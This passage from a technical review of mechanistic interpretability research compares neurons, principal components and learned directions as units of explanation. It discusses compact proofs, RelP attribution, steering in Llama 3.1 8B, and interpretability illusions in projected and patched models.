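The complexity side of the trade-off relates to the third premise, that people can follow only a few units. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define an explanation's complexity as the mental effort needed to understand it, but the formulas they found in the literature all measure some kind of size.

Circuit researchers usually count units or connections, and the count depends on what they treat as one unit. An MLP block is one component in Li and Subramani's coarser circuits, although it contains thousands of neurons. A direction also counts as one unit, but writing one down across an MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes 14,336 numbers.

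Another measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write the explanation down. Arora and colleagues' circuit for subject–verb agreement has about 200 of Llama's 458,752 neurons, and listing them takes only about 2,500 bits. But each neuron has 12,288 weights, so specifying exactly what they all compute takes about 2.5 million numbers. An explanation of what the circuit computes is short only if a few words can replace most of those numbers.

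Counting neurons can also make an explanation look harder than it is. In the network that computes every AND at once, about 100 neurons together compute the AND of inputs A and B, but the phrase "all neurons that receive both A and B" describes them all.

Experiments with people measure effort more directly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey, describes a study that counted the operations a person must do mentally to use a model. The more operations a model required, the less well people could predict its output and how that output would change with the input. The formula for the first exclusive-or network takes six operations: two subtractions, two ReLUs, one addition and one multiplication. The rule "1 if exactly one input is on" describes the same function and is much easier to use. An operation count therefore depends on how the explanation is written.

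*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that made identical predictions but differed in the number of input features and in whether their workings were visible. Participants were better at predicting the output of a visible model with few features. But they were no better at following the model when it was right, and seeing its workings made them worse at noticing large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues suspect that information overload made the mistakes harder to notice.

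These results support a modest version of the third premise, that people find it harder to predict what a model will do when they have more parts to track. However, the participants worked with a model's input features, not its neurons, so the experiments don't establish how many neurons a person can follow. They also show that a short, accurate explanation can fail to help with the task someone wanted it for.

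### Proofs as a test of explanations

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the trade-off between how simple an explanation is and how well it matches a model, using quantities that a computer can check. They used explanations to prove that the model's accuracy is at least some number. A shorter proof means a simpler explanation, and a tighter bound means a closer match to the model.

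They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found a simple explanation. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number that gets the most attention.

A proof that uses no explanation has to run the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. A proof that uses part of the explanation only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, because the model's structure guarantees that if it succeeds on these, it also succeeds on the rest. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and approximate more of the model.

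| Proof | Computer operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder error bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first shortcut reduces the work by a factor of about four million and loosens the bound by less than five percentage points. Later shortcuts loosen it much more for the same reduction in work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) suggests judging explanations by whether they give a tighter bound for the same length of proof or a shorter proof of the same bound.

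The bounds fall because a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation omits. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, because it sets the unexplained parts to the values that do the most damage. Ordinary ablation can make an omission look far less damaging. When Gross and colleagues set the part of the attention calculation that depends on word order to zero, average accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

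Small errors can also add up. One pattern accounts for most of the attention calculation and is about 620 times as strong as the next, but the calculation is a product of several matrices. Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The estimated error was then orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

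Proof length is still only a proxy for human effort, since nobody would work through two million operations by hand. The models are also tiny, and Gross and colleagues say that the proofs led to no new kind of insight. Their results are more informative about the word "faithful" in the argument's conclusion. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, a short explanation could be accurate on nearly all inputs without there being a short proof of its accuracy. They suggest arguing about typical errors instead of the worst ones, which would allow shorter proofs but give up the guarantee.

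## Explaining a behaviour with a few neurons

Networks that compute many ANDs can spread each one over dozens of neurons, as the argument's second premise requires. The evidence is mixed on whether networks trained on images and text do the same. Researchers have found single neurons with a large, clear effect, but also layers in which no small set of neurons accounts for much of the behaviour.

### Early searches for meaningful neurons

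In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on this "sentiment neuron" correctly classified 92.3% of film reviews in a standard test set, while a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.9%. The researchers could also make the network write praise or complaints by fixing the unit's value.

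People usually name a neuron by reading the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that this can mislead. For neurons in BERT, an early transformer from Google, they collected the most activating sentences from several datasets. A neuron's sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, but the theme could change between datasets. Each dataset covers only a small part of all possible English sentences, so a neuron that responds to something complicated can appear to respond to something simple.

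In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues made the search more systematic with a method called sparse probing. They trained linear classifiers to detect a feature from a layer's activations, but allowed each classifier to use only k neurons. If one neuron does about as well as many, the feature has something close to its own neuron. They tested more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, the models represented many features with combinations of neurons. In middle layers, some features of the wider context, such as the language of a text, seemed to have dedicated neurons.

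A successful probe doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the neuron. Setting the sentiment neuron to a fixed value was a stronger test because it changed the text the network generated. Two more recent studies also intervene on the network, and they reach opposite conclusions about neurons.

### The case against neurons: AlexNet

AlexNet is a neural network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared its neurons with its principal components. Principal components are perpendicular directions, each chosen to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible, and each usually mixes many neurons. Dey and colleagues call an explanation "complete" if it accurately reflects what the network does, a broader sense than in the completeness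 score for circuits.

They took an activation vector from each of many images in ImageNet, the dataset on which AlexNet was trained, and measured the share of the variance that the top k directions explain:

(variance along the top k directions) / (total variance of the layer).

Dey and colleagues needed 42 principal components to explain 80% of the variance in the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons. Using individual neurons instead, they needed the 2,782 with the highest variance, about two thirds of the layer.

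By definition, the top k principal components explain at least as much variance as any other k perpendicular directions, including k single neurons, so they were bound to do at least as well as the neurons here. The size of the gap, 42 components to 2,782 neurons, is informative because it means that AlexNet's neurons vary together in large groups. If they had varied independently, each principal component would have coincided with a neuron and the two counts would have been equal.

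Variance is also an imperfect measure of what a neuron contributes. Dey and colleagues recorded the weighted sums before the ReLU, so a neuron whose sum varies between −10 and −2 adds to the variance even though its output is always zero.

They therefore also removed principal components from the activations one at a time, starting with those of highest variance, and measured how far AlexNet's accuracy fell. In most layers, accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of neurons. This is good evidence that the components matter to the classifier. But in the first fully connected layer, removing 42 components deletes 80% of the variance, while removing 42 neurons deletes much less, so the comparison favours the components. Removing equal amounts of variance would show more clearly whether the classifier depends on the components for some reason other than their high variance.

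The last part of the study tested whether people could make sense of each direction. Dey and colleagues took a series of points along a direction and found image patches whose activation vectors were closest to each point. They showed 22 participants two versions of this strip of images, one in the right order and one shuffled, and asked which changed coherently from left to right. Guessing would give 50% correct answers. In every layer, participants did better on average with principal components than with neurons, and the difference was especially large in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

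The way the strips were made probably contributed to this result. The distance between two activation vectors depends on all the neurons in the layer, so a neuron that accounts for little of the variance has little influence on which patches are closest. Its strip can look random even if the neuron responds to something definite. Participants also only had to judge whether a direction had a visible order, which they could do without being able to predict how AlexNet would classify an image.

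### The case for neurons: subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues asked how many MLP neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose between two forms of a verb. They used sentences from four templates.

| Template | Incomplete sentence | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
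| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

The third template is harder than the first because the noun nearest the verb, "managers", differs in number from the subject. Each sentence had a partner in which the subject switched between singular and plural, which made the other verb correct.

For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to score every neuron by its effect on the logit difference between the two verbs. They kept the k highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average values and tested the result on 40 new pairs. Using a scoring method called RelP, they reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons.

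The completeness score rules out much OR-type redundancy, at least for these sentences. Removing the 200 neurons had almost the same effect as removing every neuron, so there is no large group of other neurons that can replace the 200.

Neurons still gave smaller circuits than the other units in the comparison when the scoring method had no partner sentences and compared each activation with zero instead. Arora and colleagues also tested two Gemma 2 models from Google, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and report that the results support their conclusions.

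### Measuring before the down-projection

Earlier studies of circuits found neurons to be a poor choice of unit. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to those studies treating a block's output coordinates as its neurons. A block computes 14,336 activations, which a matrix called the down-projection then maps to the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues used the activations instead of the output coordinates, the circuits became about 100 times smaller, even though there are 3.5 times as many activations to choose from.

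Suppose the residual stream has four coordinates, and a neuron with an activation of 4 writes along the direction (½, ½, ½, ½). It adds (2, 2, 2, 2) to the stream. If later layers respond to the sum of the coordinates, the neuron contributes 8. A circuit can capture this contribution with one unit before the down-projection but needs four units after it. Keeping only one of those four preserves a quarter of the contribution.

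In Llama, a neuron's direction has 4,096 coordinates. If the neuron's effect on the answer were spread evenly over them, a circuit would have to keep about 3,700 to preserve 90% of that effect. Real effects are uneven, so fewer would be enough, and many neurons can share the same coordinates. A circuit can still contain far more output coordinates than there are neurons responsible for the behaviour.

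The coordinates of the residual stream are also somewhat arbitrary. If one rotated the stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would compute exactly the same function. (The scaling factors in Llama's normalisation steps would first have to move into the neighbouring matrices.) Each new coordinate would be a mixture of the old ones, so a circuit made of coordinates would have to change, but the neurons' activations would stay the same. Arora and colleagues hypothesise that circuits are smaller before the down-projection because the nonlinear function singles out the neurons as units there.

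### How RelP scores a neuron

Finding the 200 neurons by trial and error would be very slow. Ablating each of the model's 458,752 neurons in turn takes one run of the model per neuron for every sentence, and several times as many if one ablates each token position separately. Researchers therefore estimate a neuron's effect from a gradient, which gives the slope of the output with respect to every neuron in a single backward pass. The estimate for a neuron v is

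score = (v(x) − v(x′)) × (slope of the logit difference with respect to v),

where x is the original sentence and x′ its partner. This would be exact if the rest of the network were linear. Since it isn't, the slope at one point can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change.

A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between v(x′) and v(x). Arora and colleagues used ten points, which takes ten backward passes. The estimates can still be noisy in deep models. With this method, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

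RelP takes a single slope, but from a simplified copy of the network. The copy computes the same values as the original on the given sentence, but treats some quantities as constants in the backward pass.

| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation, which divides a vector by its typical size | Hold the divisor constant |
| SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), where σ is an S-shaped function | Hold σ(z) constant |
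| Attention, which takes a weighted sum over tokens | Hold the weights constant |
| Multiplication of a neuron's two sums | Halve the slope for each factor |

The last two lines of the calculation below show what this does for one Llama neuron. Suppose its two weighted sums are g = 2 and u = 3, so its activation is SiLU(2) × 3, or 5.28. One can divide the credit between the sums by multiplying each by its slope.

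| Method | Credit to g | Credit to u | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary slopes | 6.54 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
| RelP | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |

Credits computed from ordinary slopes add up to more than twice the activation being explained, partly because each factor in a product of two gets full credit, an error that can grow over 32 layers. RelP's credits add up to the activation itself. Arora and colleagues prove that the total of RelP's scores is conserved from layer to layer, provided that the slopes at each multiplication are halved.

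RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost all of Arora and colleagues' comparisons and closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders. Jafari and colleagues developed the method at about the same time and named it. Arora and colleagues were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons and the connections between them.

Holding attention weights constant is a strong simplification. A neuron may affect the output mainly by changing where a later layer attends, and RelP will miss that effect. But RelP uses the simplified copy only to rank the neurons. All the faithfulness and completeness scores come from ablations in the original model, so a bad ranking would make the neurons look worse than they are.

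### From Dallas to Austin

Choosing between two verbs takes little reasoning, so Arora and colleagues also studied questions that take two steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", a model might first find the state, Texas, and then its capital. The researchers wrote 50 such questions for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues used RelP to score each neuron's contribution to the sum of the five highest logits, and kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5%. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand, which left 257. Each neuron already had a short description from another research project. In that project, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and the researchers kept the one from which a second model could best predict the neuron's activations. Arora and colleagues read the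 descriptions, picked 23 neurons whose descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted those neurons into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Capitals in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | States in several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Places in Texas; mainly Houston |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Text in which a capital is named |
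| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

Some of these labels are loose. One of the two "Dallas" neurons has a description mostly about Houston, and the words ending in "un" are related to Austin only by sound or spelling.

Arora and colleagues tested each group by multiplying the activations of all its neurons by a constant between −4 and 4, which is called steering, and looking at the model's new answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state, as expected if these neurons supply the state and others turn a state into its capital. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "State", and the changes fitted the roles the groups were thought to have.

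Arora and colleagues then steered only the highest-scoring neuron in the "Say a capital" group, neuron 8,079 in layer 23, on all 50 questions. They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2. On most questions, this was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The model then stops at the intermediate step, which is good evidence that the step from state to capital happens inside the network and that this neuron plays a large part in it.

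In the network that computes every AND at once, removing one neuron changes each reading by only about 1%. Neuron 8,079 in Llama has a much larger effect, so Llama's neurons don't all contribute equally to naming a capital. But Arora and colleagues chose this neuron because it had the highest score in its group, and most neurons have a much smaller effect.

Steering also tests something different from the agreement tests. It shows that a group of neurons can change the answer. Showing that the 23 neurons are enough to produce the answer would require ablating all the others, including the 234 that the method found but the researchers set aside.

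### How both results can be right

The two studies differ in almost every choice that affects how many neurons one needs.

| | Dey and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | AlexNet | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Place of measurement | Before the ReLU | After the nonlinear function |
| Inputs | Photographs of 1,000 classes | One sentence template at a time |
| What has to survive | The layer's variance and overall accuracy | The difference between two logits |
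| Basis for choosing neurons | Variance over all inputs | Effect on the task |
| Alternative to neurons | Principal components | Sparse autoencoders and output coordinates |

The inputs and the basis for choosing neurons could by themselves account for the disagreement. For example, a layer of 5,000 neurons might do 1,000 unrelated jobs, each with five neurons of its own that always rise and fall together. If every neuron has the same variance, explaining 80% of the layer's variance takes 4,000 neurons or 800 principal components, while explaining one job takes five neurons or one direction. Someone studying the whole layer would reasonably conclude that neurons are a poor unit, and someone studying one job that they are a good one.

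One could check whether AlexNet is like this layer by selecting neurons according to their effect on one decision, such as telling two breeds of dog apart, and counting how many are needed for that decision.

The networks themselves may differ too. Arora and colleagues suggest that the multiplication inside Llama's neurons might let a layer represent more features while keeping few neurons active for each, and that newer designs in which each input uses only part of the MLP strengthen this effect. AlexNet uses neither design. They didn't compare otherwise identical models with and without these parts, so this explanation is a guess.

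The second premise therefore fails for subject–verb agreement in Llama when measured against the size of the model, but 200 neurons are still a lot for a reader. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) reports studies in which explanations of image classifiers became much less useful to people once they involved more than 32 concepts. Labelled concepts are easier to read than neurons, so the limit for neurons is probably no higher, unless people can treat several neurons as one item. The 257 neurons for the Dallas question are about eight times this limit, while the 23 chosen by hand are within it.

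### What the small circuits leave out

The figure of 200 neurons applies to one template at a time. Arora and colleagues built a separate circuit for each template and tested it on sentences of the same form, so a circuit for all of English agreement could be much larger. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of neurons can also vary greatly from one input to the next.

Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. A circuit of 200 nodes may therefore contain fewer than 200 different neurons, which makes the circuit easier to read. But counting this way also gives the method more nodes to choose from, about 2.75 million for a six-token sentence. The circuit can keep a neuron at the position where it helps and replace it with its average everywhere else. An explanation in terms of these nodes has to include where in the sentence each neuron matters, and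 those positions may not carry over to a sentence with a different structure.

The count of 200 neurons leaves out part of the computation. The test ablates only MLP neurons, so the attention layers keep running. In "The athlete that the managers like", attention has to carry the information that "athlete" is singular past "managers" to the end of the sentence. Mean ablation also preserves any activity that is the same for all the test sentences. The 200 neurons therefore explain only how the MLP layers distinguish singular from plural subjects in sentences of a given form.

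A list of neurons doesn't include the connections between them either. Arora and colleagues tested these separately, starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to about 500,000 possible connections. Their best method needed around 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. So a diagram of how the neurons behind agreement affect one another does not yet fit on a page, although a list of those neurons does. Better ways of choosing connections might reduce the number needed.

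The weakest step in the analysis of the Dallas question is the selection of neurons by hand. Neurons with clear descriptions are the most likely to fit a story about states and capitals, and the 234 neurons set aside also passed the threshold for their effect on the output. Someone looking for neurons that fit a different story might have found some too. As the finding about BERT suggests, a description that fits a neuron on one collection of text also may not fit it on another. Steering partly protects against these errors, because steering a group with the wrong label should change the answer in the wrong way. But Arora and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each group, which makes it easier to find a setting that works.

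Arora and colleagues say that principled ways to group neurons, and better automatic descriptions of neurons and groups, would help with circuits that are still too large to read easily. They say their follow-up work, ADAG (2026), makes much progress on both with a pipeline that traces and describes circuits automatically. With such a pipeline, researchers wouldn't have to choose the groups by hand, but the groups would still need the same tests. In the Dallas circuit, for example, six neurons had descriptions that all fitted the label "State", but steering them together didn't change the model's top answer.

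## Projecting activity onto a few directions

The neurons in a layer often vary together, so a few directions can account for most of the layer's activity, as 42 components did for one layer of AlexNet. According to the argument's fourth premise, an explanation of only those directions describes a different function from the one the network computes. The size of the difference depends on what the later layers do with the activity the explanation leaves out.

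### Principal component analysis

The usual way to choose the directions is principal component analysis (PCA), which Pearson (1901) and Hotelling (1933) developed. Barez and colleagues recount that Elman used it in 1991 to follow how activity in the hidden layer of a small recurrent network changed from word to word.

PCA starts from the activation vectors h for a sample of inputs. For example, two neurons might give the vectors (7, 7), (1, 1), (5, 3) and (3, 5) on four inputs. Subtracting their mean μ = (4, 4) leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). PCA then computes the covariance matrix C, the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ. The diagonal entries of C are the variances of the two neurons, which are both 5 here. The other entries measure how strongly the neurons vary together, and are both 4.

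The variance along a direction u of length one is uᵀCu. Each principal component is the direction that maximises this variance while being perpendicular to the earlier components. In the example, the components are (1, 1)/√2, with variance 9, and (1, −1)/√2, with variance 1.

To keep only the first k components, one projects each vector's distance from the mean onto them:

h̃ = μ + (u₁·(h − μ))u₁ + … + (uₖ·(h − μ))uₖ.

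The share of variance explained (the variance along the kept components divided by the total) also equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared distance between h and h̃ to the total variance. It therefore measures how closely, on average, the projection reproduces the activation vectors for the sampled inputs. The formula doesn't include the weights applied to the layer's activations.

The first component in the example explains 90% of the variance. But if a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂), projecting onto that component removes the only input the neuron responds to.

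| Activation vector | After projection | ReLU(h₁ − h₂) before | ReLU(h₁ − h₂) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | (7, 7) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 3) | (4, 4) | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 5) | (4, 4) | 0 | 0 |

### 99% of the variance and none of the behaviour

A projection can preserve nearly all of a layer's variance and still lose the information that determines the model's behaviour. Suppose a layer records the length of the text so far along one direction, with variance 100, and whether the subject is plural along a perpendicular direction, with variance 1. The model chooses between "are" and "is" using only the plural direction. Projecting onto the length direction preserves 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance, but the result contains no information about which verb is right. Projecting onto the plural direction instead would fully preserve the model's choice of verb, even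 though it keeps only about 1% of the variance.

More generally, let the logit difference between the two verbs be a times the length coordinate plus b times the plural coordinate, and let the two coordinates be uncorrelated. Keeping only the length direction then preserves the following share of the variance in the logit difference:

100a²/(100a² + b²).

| Weight on length (a) | Weight on plural (b) | Share of activity kept | Share of the output's variance kept |
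|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% | 50% |
| 1 | 30 | 99% | 10% |
| 0 | 1 | 99% | 0% |

The two shares agree when the output gives both directions equal weight. Training need not make the weights equal, because a large weight can make up for a small activation. If the two directions are single ReLU neurons, dividing the length neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged. But the length neuron's variance falls from 100 to 0.01, and the plural neuron then accounts for 99% of the total variance.

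The share of the output's variance that a direction preserves also depends on which texts are sampled. With equal weights, the length direction preserves 99% over texts of all lengths but half over texts of similar length, where the variance along that direction might be only 1.

Discarding one direction can destroy the behaviour even if all directions have the same variance and the output uses them all equally. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that computes the exclusive-or of m independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. With ten inputs, any nine carry 90% of the variance, but they predict the output no better than chance because the remaining input determines whether the total is odd or even.

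Yeh and her colleagues therefore score a set of directions by

(best accuracy from the kept directions − chance)/(model's accuracy − chance),

which is 0 for the nine inputs and 1 for all ten. They call this completeness, but unlike the completeness score for circuits, a higher value is better. To find the best accuracy, they train a small extra network to rebuild the layer's activity from the kept directions. A high score therefore shows that the necessary information survives in those directions, while the original network might still fail if it received only the projection.

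### Balanced brackets and computer code

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether projection has similar effects in trained transformers. They also tested whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar inputs still matches it on new kinds of input.

Their first models learned to complete strings of balanced brackets, such as ([])[], with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had two layers, one attention head per layer and a residual-stream width of 32. An attention head computes a query and a key for each token, and each token attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with its query.

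To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The first layer appeared to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second attended to the latest opening bracket at the current depth. In the string `([]`, the depths are 1, 2 and 1. At the last position, the second layer should therefore attend to the round bracket, which opened at depth 1, and the model should predict a closing round bracket.

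Friedman and colleagues collected the second layer's queries and keys on 1,000 training strings. They used singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA, to find the directions that account for most of the queries' and keys' size, then ran the model with the queries and keys projected onto the top few directions. In a separate test, they sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.

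They scored predictions of closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. The original models were perfect on patterns of opening and closing that had appeared in training with other types of bracket, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting.

With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns it disagreed considerably more often, although the original still answered almost all of them correctly. Agreement also fell on new patterns when the model was simplified by clustering. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did poorly at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, where the original succeeded.

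The leading directions separated odd depths from even ones, which is useful because an opening bracket and the position just before its match always have the same parity. But the model also has to tell depth 3 from depth 5. When the simplified model attended to the wrong place in a new pattern, that place was generally an even number of positions from the right one. These errors suggest that the finer distinctions lie in directions with less variance, which the projection removed.

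Friedman and colleagues also tried replacing the second layer's attention with one-hot attention, in which each token attends only to its highest-scoring token. This simplified model matched the original on familiar and new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but also attended to other tokens, and one-hot attention removes this interference. Someone relying on the one-hot model would therefore overestimate how well the original handles new inputs, whereas the projected model would lead them to underestimate it.

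The second set of models predicted the next character of code. They had four layers with four heads each and were trained on about 202,000 Java functions. Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time and measured how often the model's prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original model predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions.

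The largest gap came from a head that helps the model repeat a word from earlier in the function. When this head's queries and keys were reduced from 64 dimensions to 16, the model's predictions for repeated words matched the original model's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in another language. The gap was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, perhaps because the model can predict these from nearby characters.

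| Simplification | Familiar inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket model, four dimensions | Nearly 100% agreement | Considerably lower agreement on new patterns |
| Bracket model, one-hot attention | Close match | More accurate than the original on deep nesting |
| Code model, one head in 16 dimensions, repeated words | 75% agreement | As low as 61% in another language |

New inputs don't always expose a gap. No gap appeared on Java functions with deeper nesting, possibly because other features of human-written code help to predict the brackets. Nor did one appear on a test from SCAN, a dataset of short commands, in which a model had to use the verb "jump" in new combinations. Earlier work had found that models that generalise well represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions fitted to the familiar verbs would probably suit "jump" too.

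The directions might also match the original better if researchers fitted them on the new inputs as well, but that would require knowing those inputs in advance. All of these models are small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part of a model at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could widen the gaps.

### Why important features can have little variance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) offer a possible reason for these gaps. They trained a four-layer network to compute two features at once from a list of 32 zeros and ones, with a separate output for each feature. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The trained network got both right on every test input.

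A feature's share of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations is the fraction explained by a linear regression on that feature's value. The easy feature explained far more variance than the hard one, although the network computed both perfectly. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature was barely visible.

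When Lampinen and colleagues kept only two components of the network's activity, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly. Its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Training a network on more easy features pushed the hard feature into even later components.

They also checked that the network used the activity they had measured. Adding or subtracting a feature's direction could flip the network's answer for that feature on every test input while leaving its answers for the other feature unchanged. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller change in the activations than flipping the answer for the other one. As in the example with plural subjects, a small difference in activity was enough to control the output.

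Part of the imbalance arose because the network learned the easy feature first. The gap narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained it on the hard feature first. A hard feature can also be represented in more ways, for example by storing intermediate steps. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted the activity for every pattern of the relevant inputs. A feature present in 10% of the training examples also had less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them, although the network again learned both.

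These biases sometimes favour hard features. In one image experiment, a type of network called a ResNet represented shape most strongly, although shape was the hardest of the three features to learn. With one common training method and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the small network represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that low-variance directions always matter more.

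### A direction that works by another route

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is an alternative to PCA that chooses directions by their effect on the output. It starts from a variable in a proposed algorithm, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence. According to *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), DAS then uses gradient descent to rotate the activation space until one or more axes best carry that variable.

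The test for this is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. It works like resample ablation, but here it replaces input B's activity with input A's only along a direction v:

h = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

If v carries the variable, the output should change the same way the algorithm's output does when its variable changes. DAS searches for the direction for which the two changes match most often. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that there are often too many combinations to test, so researchers estimate the score from randomly sampled inputs.

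Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the network normally uses the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output is x. The value h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, and h₃ both varies with the input and affects the output. The table shows the effect of patching from A (x = 5) into B (x = 1).

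| Direction | Hidden values after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the mixture changes the output just as patching h₃ does, although patching either of the mixture's two parts alone has no effect. h₁ supplies the difference between the inputs, and patching the mixture transfers some of that difference to h₂, which affects the output. Makelov and his co-authors call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch activates a path the network normally doesn't use.

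Projection doesn't reveal the illusion either. Keeping only the mixture gives (x/2, x/2, 0), so the output is still x, and removing it gives (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is 0. So under zero ablation, the mixture gets perfect scores on this toy network, with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The mixture still falls short of causal deployment, the fifth level on the scale of Shi and colleagues, because the change doesn't follow the claimed route.

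Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing which of two names completes a sentence. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information about the order of the names to the residual stream, and later heads read it. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads but seems to contribute little. Its 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so the down-projection discards at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity.

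The researchers used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much this reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that, on average, the patch made the model favour the wrong name.

| Activity patched | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name chosen |
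|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part that the down-projection keeps | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its part that the down-projection discards | 0% | 0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer's activity slightly helped the model choose the right name, but replacing activity along a single direction removed almost half of the logit difference. Removing the part of this direction that the down-projection discards eliminated most of the effect, even though that part has no effect by itself. The direction works mainly by using differences in the discarded activity to drive a path that usually varies little. The direction in the residual stream passed a similar check. It kept an effect of 127.5% without its causally disconnected part, and it agreed with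 what researchers already knew about the circuit.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. A test for illusions could therefore reject good explanations. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

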